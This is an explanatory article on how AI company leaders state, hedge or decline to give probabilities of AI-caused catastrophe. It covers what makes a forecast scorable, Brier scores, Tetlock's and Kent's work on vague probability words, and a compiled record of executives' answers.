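# Vagueness in AI executives' stated probabilities of catastrophe

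## What a stated probability of catastrophe is, and what makes it checkable

On 30 July 2026 a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low" but would not give a number or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He added that anyone willing to put an exact figure on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he had come out in favour of legislation to slow AI development a day earlier.

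People who run AI companies are now often asked for their P(doom), short for "probability of doom". This is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, an outcome that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Some executives answer with a wide range, some with a phrase, and some decline. Altman's "very low" is a verbal probability expression, a word or phrase used in place of a number. A listener may want to compare such an answer with another executive's, or hold the speaker to it ten years later. How well the listener can do either depends partly on the missing number, and at least as much on which event the speaker is assigning a probability to.

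### What counts as doom

The term began as insiders' slang. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, citing a 2023 New York Times article, traces its first use to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. It became much more widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend), backed him on X. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

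Journalists have defined P(doom) differently for their readers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) counts only human extinction as doom, while Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* counts a catastrophe severe enough to threaten human survival. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) observes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Everyone could survive a loss of control. *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the term also covers a future in which everyone lives a very good life but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it might have had.

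One person's probability of catastrophe can vary widely depending on which event it refers to. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano once split his estimate by outcome, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the breakdown. He put 22% on an AI takeover and 11% on most humans dying because of one. He put another 9% on most humans dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war, and 15% on humanity spoiling its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. The chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI is then 46% (22 + 9 + 15). Christiano could truthfully have given his P(doom) as 11%, 20% (11 + 9), 22% or 46%, depending on which outcomes he counted as doom.

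Group forecasts show the same pattern. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophes from any cause. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then.

Stated probabilities also differ in their deadlines and background assumptions. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some of the things people mean by the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across the board), or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. These probabilities depend on different disputes, so someone who doubts that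 language models can lead to AGI may, without contradiction, give a tiny figure for the next ten years and a large one conditional on superintelligence.

A commenter under King's post imagined two people who don't say which event they mean. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity very probably loses power to AI. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction. Bob thinks the loss of power is 95% likely and accepts it as a consequence of building AI, but Alice believes he puts it at 5%. They agree almost completely about the future but think they disagree widely. The reverse must also happen, when two speakers both say "10%" and think they agree but mean different events.

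### Four parts of a scorable statement

A scorable statement is a forecast that somebody else can grade afterwards. It needs an event, a deadline, the conditions under which it applies, and a probability. Here is an invented one:

> If Congress passes no licensing law for AI models before 2028, there is a 20% probability that a cyberattack by AI agents cuts off electricity to at least a million Americans for a full day before the end of 2030.

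Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that an attack on the power grid will cause a blackout of a specified size and length by the end of 2030. In January 2031, anyone with access to a newspaper archive can check whether this happened. If the forecaster instead writes only that such an attack "could" come, no outcome counts against the claim. If the forecast keeps the 20% but has no deadline, the forecaster can say in 2031, and again in 2041, that the blackout is still coming. If the forecast is of "serious damage to the grid", people can disagree about whether a six-hour outage in Ohio counts, with no way to settle it.

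The conditions are the easiest part of a forecast to forget. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of an attack if Congress passes no licensing law, but Congress passes one in 2027 and no attack follows. The condition was not met, so the forecast can't be scored. Without the condition, critics would count the absence of an attack against the forecaster, who would reply, perhaps correctly, that the law had prevented one.

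By this standard, the question Altman was asked on Capitol Hill was already too vague. The reporter specified an event, the end of humanity, but no date or conditions, so even an answer of "2%" would have been impossible to grade. Some of the vagueness in executives' answers comes from the way people question them.

Hubinger's claim is easier to check. His post gives an event (all humans dead) and a deadline (ten years from September 2026), but only a lower bound on the probability, since ">10%" covers anything from just over 10% to certainty. He stated no conditions. Others changed the claim when they repeated it. Shendruk turned the lower bound into a "one in ten chance" and moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon. CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) describes Altman reacting to a 10% risk of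 extinction "by decade's end", which is again about four years rather than ten. A listener who relied on these versions to hold someone to the forecast would have the wrong probability, deadline or person.

Professional forecasters write their questions more carefully. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-range questions) and members of the public. In the survey, a catastrophe means that AI directly causes the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. The deadlines are 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the two conditions are a slow world, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical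 tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So a single respondent with stable views could report anything from 0.08% to 10%, depending on which cell the questioner had in mind. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller event, an AI-driven one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

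Careful wording can also exclude events that seem to fit the question. The institute had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not meet the criterion because Anthropic had already released both models, though many readers would call it a restriction. The catastrophe question also has an ambiguity that no threshold can remove. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Even if a tenth of the world's population died, a grader would still have to decide what "caused by AI" means.

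### The Brier score

For a statement with all its parts there is a standard way to keep score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. One day is little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, because an 80% forecast leaves a 20% chance of a dry day. Similarly, a prediction market gave a 75% chance of the Supreme Court striking down Obamacare, and the court upheld the law. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* argues that a journalist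 was mistaken to call that forecast "wrong".

The score becomes informative over many days. Suppose it rains on eight of ten days. A forecaster who said 80% every day averages 0.16, one who said 100% averages 0.20, and one who said 50% averages 0.25. Researchers like the measure because forecasters get the best score, which is the lowest, by giving honest probabilities.

A forecaster who says the chance of rain is "very low" has not given a number to score. If the phrase meant 2%, the squared-error penalty for a wet day would be 0.96; if it meant 20%, the penalty would be 0.64. The scorer would have to pick the number, and the forecaster could always object to the choice.

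### Tetlock's complaint

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, has studied vague forecasts for decades. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that prominent pundits make dramatic claims while "not specifying the conditions, or a time frame, or likelihood", so nobody can assess their accuracy. He called it a survival skill to appear to go out on a limb without doing so.

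Tetlock contrasts Thomas Friedman, a famous New York Times columnist who hedges his warnings with "could" and "may", with Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist in Nebraska who put numbers on hundreds of questions over four years and earned an excellent score. Researchers know a lot about Flack's accuracy but almost nothing about Friedman's. When Tetlock's team invited pundits to compete, more than 90% declined, some saying they were not in the prediction business.

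The Good Judgment Project's *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha-pundits* (2015), a proposal from Tetlock's research team, acknowledged that there was no way to score which leading pundits had been right about what, because they so rarely made testable claims. Tetlock jokes, in an example repeated in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, that he can confidently forecast that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow, and he won't have been wrong if they don't.

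The economics writer Tim Harford applied the complaint to P(doom) in the Financial Times in September 2026. He began with an invented forecast that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis, which sounds authoritative but does not define a currency crisis or give a deadline. As Harford describes it, Tetlock's remedy is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

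Brier scores can't show which stated probability of extinction was the most sensible. Anyone alive to do the grading must enter a 0 for extinction, so the lowest probability gets the best score regardless of its merit. Tetlock's demand for clear wording applies easily to P(doom), but his method of holding forecasters accountable works only for events that someone survives to grade.

One way around the difficulty of checking forecasts of extinction is to forecast smaller disasters, which people can observe. Harford describes a project Tetlock has joined, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. A good record on the smaller losses might tell us something about forecasts of the larger ones, but nobody has been able to test whether skill at forecasting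 accidents carries over to extinction.

### Two reasons for the same words

Tetlock's survival skill is an example of strategic vagueness, which means stating one's beliefs less precisely because precision would harm one's interests. Vagueness can also be honest imprecision, which means speaking vaguely because one's evidence supports no precise probability. In the same class, Tetlock considered whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way, and the best he could do was "somewhere between .0001 and .9999". He had no shareholders to reassure on this question, and he had built a career on asking other people for numbers, so his vagueness was probably honest.

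Some imprecision about AI is almost certainly honest. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has since warned about the technology, told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to Scribner, Hinton put the figure at 10% to 20% on CNN and called all such numbers wild guesses. A speaker can therefore admit ignorance and still offer a rough range. But someone who shares Hinton's doubts could reasonably conclude that publishing a guess would mislead people, who tend to remember the number and forget the caveat.

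A precise answer isn't proof of candour either. Harford retells a story from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer whom Louis XI of France meant to execute. Asked by the king to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die exactly three days before the king. The forecast was specific, but he made it to save his life.

In his July reply, Altman called the odds "very low" and made a modest joke about statistics. An executive who privately believed 5% and dreaded seeing it in a headline could answer that way, and so could one who had tried to work out a figure and found nothing solid to base it on. Either could also say, as Altman told Fortune that September according to CNA, that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate.

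## What AI executives have said when asked for the odds

Altman had been talking publicly about AI and the end of humanity for more than a decade when the TMZ reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill. Leaders of other AI companies have faced the same question, mostly on podcasts and television and lately in front of legislators. The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled many of the answers from before 2025, and the table lists the main ones along with later answers. It includes an event or deadline only where the speaker or questioner named one.

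| Speaker | Date | Venue | Words | Event named | Deadline named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2015 | Public remark | "AI will probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016 | Interview | "more hysterical" | Fear of an AI takeover | None |
| Altman | January 2023 | Question-and-answer session | "Lights out for all of us" | Worst case for AI | None |
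| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | February 2023 | CBS Mornings | "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem" | "Lights out for humanity" | None |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | April 2023 | 60 Minutes | "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing" | Loss of control | "At some point" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | Podcast | "somewhere between 10 to 25%" | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
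| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2023 | The New Yorker | "It's no different than how microwaves work" | None | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Hard Fork podcast | Above zero; "worth researching really carefully" | None | None |
| Zuckerberg | April 2024 | Interview | Not "in the ballpark of those types of risks" | Existential risks | Work in "the next year" |
| Amodei | November 2024 | Interview | "I never liked those words" | P(doom), undefined | None |
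| Amodei | September 2025 | Axios | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Things going "really, really badly" | None |
| Altman | October 2025 | MD Meets podcast | "Big enough to take seriously" | None | None |
| Altman | 30 July 2026 | Capitol Hill | "very low" | AI wiping out humanity | None |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Fortune | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | None |
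| Altman | September 2026 | Fortune | "Whether it's 10 or eight or six" | Human extinction | End of the decade |
| Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI | 5 October 2026 | New York City Council | "I don't know" | "Worst case catastrophic scenario" | None |

Amodei is the only speaker in the table who gives his own number, and he gives no deadline for it. Two of the sixteen answers have a definite deadline. Zuckerberg's 2024 answer covers only the coming year's work. *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026), gives the end of the decade as the deadline for the 10% risk that Fortune asked Altman about.

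### Numbers and ranges

In October 2023, a podcast host asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his percentage chance of doom. Amodei replied that he had often put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That range covers the combined risk of a model itself going wrong, people, organisations or states misusing one, AI provoking conflict among them, and society being unable to handle the technology in some other way.

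Humanity could survive some of these disasters. A war that began over AI and killed a billion people would presumably count as catastrophic on the scale of civilisation, but it wouldn't be extinction. Amodei also gave one range for all the routes to catastrophe, whereas Christiano split his estimate by outcome. From Amodei's range, a listener can infer that his probability of an AI takeover was at most 25%, but not whether it was 2% or 20%.

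In November 2024 another interviewer asked what his P(doom) was "these days". In the exchange that Lovely reproduces, Amodei starts to object, the interviewer remarks that he has learned his lesson, and Amodei says that he never liked the words and finds them "kinda weird". He wanted to measure risks as they came up, with minimal disruption to economic progress, and added that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". He neither repeated his range nor withdrew it. (By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, and Prothom Alo quotes his essay urging companies to do so.)

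In September 2025, ten months after the refusal, Axios reported that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That figure is the top of his earlier range, so he appears to have become more worried. The event had also changed, because "really, really badly" leaves out the scale of the damage and the ways it could come about, both of which he gave in 2023.

Suppose that in both years Amodei believed there was a 15% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a further 10% chance of something less severe but still very bad, such as decades of mass unemployment. He could then have answered 15% in 2023, counting only the first, and 25% in 2025, counting both, without changing his mind. But if his 25% referred only to human extinction, he had probably become much more worried. Readers can't tell from the two answers whether his opinion changed, or in which direction.

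Journalists have resolved the ambiguity in different ways. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out ...*, writes that Amodei sees a 25% chance of the future going really badly, and adds in brackets that "the future" means "our existence", which makes his answer a forecast of extinction. Five weeks later, also in Fortune, Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives Amodei's P(doom) as 10% to 25%, the range from 2023.

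Shontell also reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company SpaceXAI, has a P(doom) that has "hovered between 10% and 20%", and that Amodei's is slightly higher. Shontell gives no event or date for either figure, so the comparison may mean little. Musk has also put the risk at 20%. Without more detail, it is unclear whether he had become more pessimistic or had just picked the upper end of his usual range.

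Other founders have also given numbers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave roughly 5% to 50% in a question-and-answer post on LessWrong in 2011, when the company was a year old. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, has also said 5% to 50%. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said 0% to 10% in July 2025, two months before the company's chief executive said 25%.

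### Answers that only rule out zero

A lower-bound phrase, such as "non-zero" or "cannot rule out", means only that the probability is above zero. Google DeepMind's leaders have favoured such phrases. Hassabis, then the company's chief executive and now its chair, said on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in February 2024 that the risk was above zero and worth careful research. In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that the probability was above zero and probably not negligible, but again gave no figure.

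Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune in August 2026 that the odds of catastrophe were "not zero" and that anything further would be guessing. Royle introduces the interview by promising to reveal "just how likely she thinks that doomsday scenario actually is". Ibrahim also said it would be irresponsible for companies like hers not to talk about existential risk, and that "there's a lot of things that could go wrong".

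Ibrahim was just as unwilling to predict a good outcome. Musk had said that money would stop mattering by 2036 because AI and robots would make goods so cheap. Ibrahim did not think anyone could really predict what the future would look like.

Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has talked about the danger without saying how likely it is. In April 2023 Scott Pelley of CBS News asked him about the downsides of AI, and Pichai said that at some point humanity might lose control of the technology it was developing. According to Lovely, the exchange aired in a largely paywalled extra segment of 60 Minutes. Pelley's voice-over immediately explained "control" as control over disinformation and fake images. Pichai had not limited it that way, so viewers heard about a much smaller danger than the one he had named.

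In June 2025 Fridman told Pichai that his own P(doom) was about 10%. Pichai gave no figure. He considered the underlying risk fairly high but was optimistic because he expected humanity to rally as the danger became clear. His reply involves two probabilities, and the chance of disaster if nobody reacts may be large even if the chance once people do react is small.

At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential risk", which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". Most people who use the term mean something far worse. Schmidt's definition would include a terrorist attack that killed a million people, and he said at the same event that a technology able to do that should be regulated.

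### Altman's answers since 2015

Altman has answered more often than anyone else in the table, and his answers have varied the most. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The "probably" applies to AI's rank among threats rather than to the odds of catastrophe. He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human.

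That June, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely" bring the world to an end, but that people would build some great companies first. Taken literally, the first half means a probability above 50%, the highest that any executive in the table has suggested. The second half sounds like a joke, and Lovely describes Altman's remarks on the subject as "sometimes glibly" frank, so a listener can't tell how much of the sentence he meant.

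Sam Altman's best-known line is from January 2023, when he was asked for his worst-case scenario and answered "Lights out for all of us". He was describing how bad the worst case would be, though people often repeat the line as a prediction. He could have given the same answer while believing the worst case to be extremely unlikely.

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified under oath to US senators and, Lovely notes, did not mention extinction when they asked him a similar question. Late that year, in one of his last interviews before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and that he expected "the best world ever". He could have said this whether he put the chance of extinction at 1% or 30%, since either way he would expect humanity to survive.

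In 2024 Altman mostly talked about things other than extinction. Lovely finds no mention of it in Altman's September essay *The Intelligence Age*, where the only risk he names is the effect on jobs. In December, at the New York Times' DealBook summit, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less. He said that many of the safety concerns do not arise at the moment someone builds AGI, and he expected a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. Anyone asking him about catastrophe would therefore have had to specify whether they meant catastrophe from AGI or from superintelligence.

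The same month, a Fox News interviewer asked Altman what would happen if the tool decided to take over. Altman replied that many tools, such as the internet, are already smarter than people, and that society as a whole is far more capable than any individual. He thought people know how to live with such things, provided that power is spread fairly evenly. He did not say whether he considered a takeover likely.

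By October 2025 he was willing to discuss the size of the risk, calling it "big enough to take seriously" on the podcast MD Meets. The phrase implies a probability above zero and adds a judgement about how people should respond. But the threshold for taking a risk seriously depends on the stakes. Most people would take a 1% chance of a plane crash very seriously and ignore a 1% chance of rain.

Altman called the odds "very low" on Capitol Hill in July 2026. Shontell interviewed him for Fortune for an hour on 11 September, two days after Coxon's resignation made headlines. When she asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anyone could estimate it. According to Prothom Alo, he added that everyone involved bore a huge responsibility "whether it's 10 or eight or six". He wanted companies and governments to act so that they were "not taking any of those numbers of risk",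 and believed that they could.

Altman mentioned the three numbers to say that the choice between them made no difference, because all of them were unacceptable. He did not offer any of them as his own estimate. In July he had at least described the odds, but in September he told Shontell how much risk he would tolerate without saying what he thought the odds were.

The July and September answers also concern different periods. The TMZ reporter asked about extinction with no deadline, while Prothom Alo says the September question was about extinction by the end of the decade. The chance of extinction by 2030 can't be higher than the chance of extinction at any time. So if Altman still thought the odds were "very low" with no deadline, he should have thought them at least as low for 2030. He could have told Shontell that 10% was too high, unless he counts 10% as "very low" or had changed his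 mind in the six weeks between the two answers.

He discussed tolerable risk again in an interview Politico published on 4 October. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening", such as hacks and scams, in return for the benefits of AI. He would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. He did not say how probable a loss of control would have to be to count as a catastrophic risk, and any company building powerful AI presumably runs some chance of losing control.

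### Dismissals and changes of subject

Executives at Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have said much less about the odds. In February 2023 an interviewer on CBS Mornings told Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that some very smart people feared AI could be "lights out for humanity". Nadella nodded. Asked whether this was a real concern, he said that runaway AI would be a real problem "if it happens", and that the answer was to make sure it never ran away. He proposed starting with uses in which humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge, but did not estimate whether this plan would succeed.

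In June of that year, WIRED asked Nadella whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence would come. Nadella said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", because it would bring abundance to eight billion people. He had been asked whether the technology would arrive, and in his reply he assumed that its arrival would be good.

Zuckerberg has been more dismissive. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". He compared people with this fear to someone in the 1800s worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. He thought machines would by default go on serving humans "unless we really mess something up". He gave no probability of that happening, which is what worried people would want to know.

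In April 2024, he said that nothing he or others in the field were working on over the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. Unusually, the answer specifies a time period, but it doesn't cover models built after that. Someone who thought AI would be harmless until 2027 and extremely dangerous afterwards could have agreed with it.

Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies rely on, told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. The writer, Stephen Witt, had just watched a chilling video of a robot that stared at its own hands before sorting coloured blocks. Huang compared the software to a microwave oven. He said it only processed data, and "there are so many other things to worry about". Later, taking questions from an audience, he described a "doomsday" AI that jumps out of the computer, learns by itself and starts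 pressing buttons, and said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. He still seems unworried. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* names him among those who dismissed the alarm of September 2026.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, comes closer to a probability. In 2018 he called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. On Fridman's podcast in December 2023 he said that powerful AI tools were "much more likely to help us and save us" than to hurt and destroy us. Since these outcomes exclude each other, his comparison implies a probability of destruction below 50%, but little more. It is compatible with 0.1%, and arguably with Amodei's 25%.

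### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The Statement on AI Risk, the best-known collective declaration on the subject, gives no probability. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023 for researchers and executives to sign. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Royle names Altman, Amodei and Ibrahim among them.

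The Statement names a clear event, extinction, which is less open to interpretation than "things go really, really badly". But it gives no deadline or conditions, and signing it doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. People who put the chance at 1% and at 50% could both sign, because even a 1% chance of losing everyone is plausibly enough to make the problem a global priority. Listing AI "alongside" nuclear war doesn't indicate which is likelier either. When these three signatories later spoke about the odds, Amodei said 10% to 25% (for a broader event), Altman said "very low" and Ibrahim said "not zero".

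### Answers to the New York City Council

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council asked AI companies directly for the odds of catastrophe. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, describes the hearing as the first before all 51 members since 2022. Speaker Julie Menin had called it to consider a package of AI bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives below the rank of chief executive, who testified under oath. SpaceXAI sent nobody. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

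Menin began by asking each representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", in the wording of Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council as Local Governments Take Up Safety Concerns* (2026). Like most interviewers, she didn't define the scenario or specify a time frame.

Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered "I don't know". She added that it did not matter whether the chance of something catastrophic was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. Three weeks earlier, Altman had also told Fortune that he did not know the probability, mentioned several possible values and rejected them all as too high. Dwyer's values were further apart, with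 the highest twenty times the lowest.

Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer said again that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that later in the session Menin asked why the public should accept the "bad things" Altman had mentioned to Politico the day before. Dwyer said that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted to get the technology to as many people as possible so they could benefit.

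The other companies gave no probabilities in their published remarks either. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told the council that AI was powerful enough for mistakes to have "real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust". Two former employees of AI companies, Coxon and Alex Turner, spoke more openly about the odds of humans losing control. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called their answers "troubling at best".

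## What listeners hear in "non-zero" and "very low"

Taken literally, a lower-bound phrase such as "non-zero" fits whether an executive puts the chance of extinction at 0.001% or 90%.

"Non-zero" rules out only a probability of exactly zero, which hardly anybody believes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is still zero. A person who started at exactly zero would have to stay at zero even as AI systems took over the power grid. So "non-zero" doesn't distinguish worried executives from relaxed ones. Even Zuckerberg, who called the fear of an AI takeover "hysterical", could presumably agree that the probability is non-zero.

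"Very low" is somewhat more informative than "non-zero" because it excludes high probabilities. But it has no agreed upper limit, so one speaker could use it in good faith to mean 0.001% and another to mean 5%.

Listeners usually infer more from "not zero" than its literal meaning. If a waiter volunteered that the chance of food poisoning was "not zero", many diners would leave because they would assume he had a reason to mention it, even though the statement is true of every restaurant. That assumption is weaker for an executive, who usually says "not zero" because an interviewer has just asked for the odds.

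### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies said there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay for fellow intelligence officers, that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

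Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all seen the same evidence, argued over the sentence and agreed to its wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Until Kent asked, they had not known that they disagreed about how likely the invasion was. This is one man's recollection of an informal poll, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to interpret Altman's "big enough to take seriously", which is nearly the same as the estimate's wording.

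Kent wanted analysts to keep to a short list of terms with fixed odds. "Probably not" would mean about 30%, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. He warned readers that if an estimate called it almost certain that Castro would not shoot down a U-2 spy plane, there was still an appreciable chance that he would. "Possible" would have no odds. In a ten-horse race, he wrote, it is possible for any horse to win, "even the one with three legs". Analysts would reserve the word for important events whose chances they couldn't estimate, and would stop writing "distinctly possible" or "serious possibility".

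"Non-zero" literally means any probability above zero. Kent observed that most people don't use "possible" that broadly in ordinary speech, but to mean a fairly low chance, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%. If listeners treat "not zero" like an ordinary "possible", they will hear a modest but real chance and won't think of 0.001% or 90%.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted his scheme. They liked phrases such as "may well" because an analyst often lacks the evidence to justify "probably" and would look silly writing it. Kent thought they wanted to suggest odds without stating any, which he called fudging. Both sides had a point, and people now have the same argument about executives and P(doom). Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a companion survey inside the agency, which found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few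 equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

### Measuring how well a number fits a phrase

Asking people to translate a phrase into one number hides part of its vagueness, since a person may think 10% and 20% are both reasonable readings of "unlikely". Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, measured the whole spread of readings. They showed people pairs of spinners, each with a coloured sector whose size represented a probability, and asked which spinner a phrase described better, and by how much. From the answers they worked out a curve for each person and phrase, showing how well the phrase fits each probability on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

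Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, repeated the procedure with 20 graduate students and 13 phrases, including "very unlikely". They used the six probabilities below for the low phrases. The fits are invented to show what one person's curve for "unlikely" might look like.

| Probability on the spinner | 5% | 14% | 23% | 32% | 41% | 50% |
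|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "unlikely" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

For this listener, 14% is a perfect example of "unlikely", 32% is a poor one, and 50% isn't one at all. Notice that 5% fits less well than 14%, perhaps because the listener would want a stronger phrase for it. The fits are not probabilities and needn't add up to 1. If a researcher insists on a single number, one option is the peak, 14%. Another is the average of the probabilities *p*, each weighted by its fit *μ(p)*:

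average reading = Σ *p* × *μ(p)* / Σ *μ(p)*

Here that comes to 0.523 / 2.9, or about 18%. The same listener can also give different ranges while understanding the word the same way. Of the probabilities offered, "unlikely" covers those from 5% to 23% if the listener counts only fits of at least 0.5, and those from 5% to 41% if they count any fit above zero.

Real curves are often wide. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, a 1995 research review by Budescu and Wallsten, reports that the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and more than 50 for "possible". The curves also differ from person to person, and Wallsten and colleagues found these differences to be large but stable, so they weren't just the result of careless answers. In one experiment, about two thirds of the curves for "unlikely" rose to a peak and fell again, while a quarter only fell.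 A falling curve means that the word fits better the smaller the chance is, while a peaked curve means that a chance can be too small to count as "unlikely".

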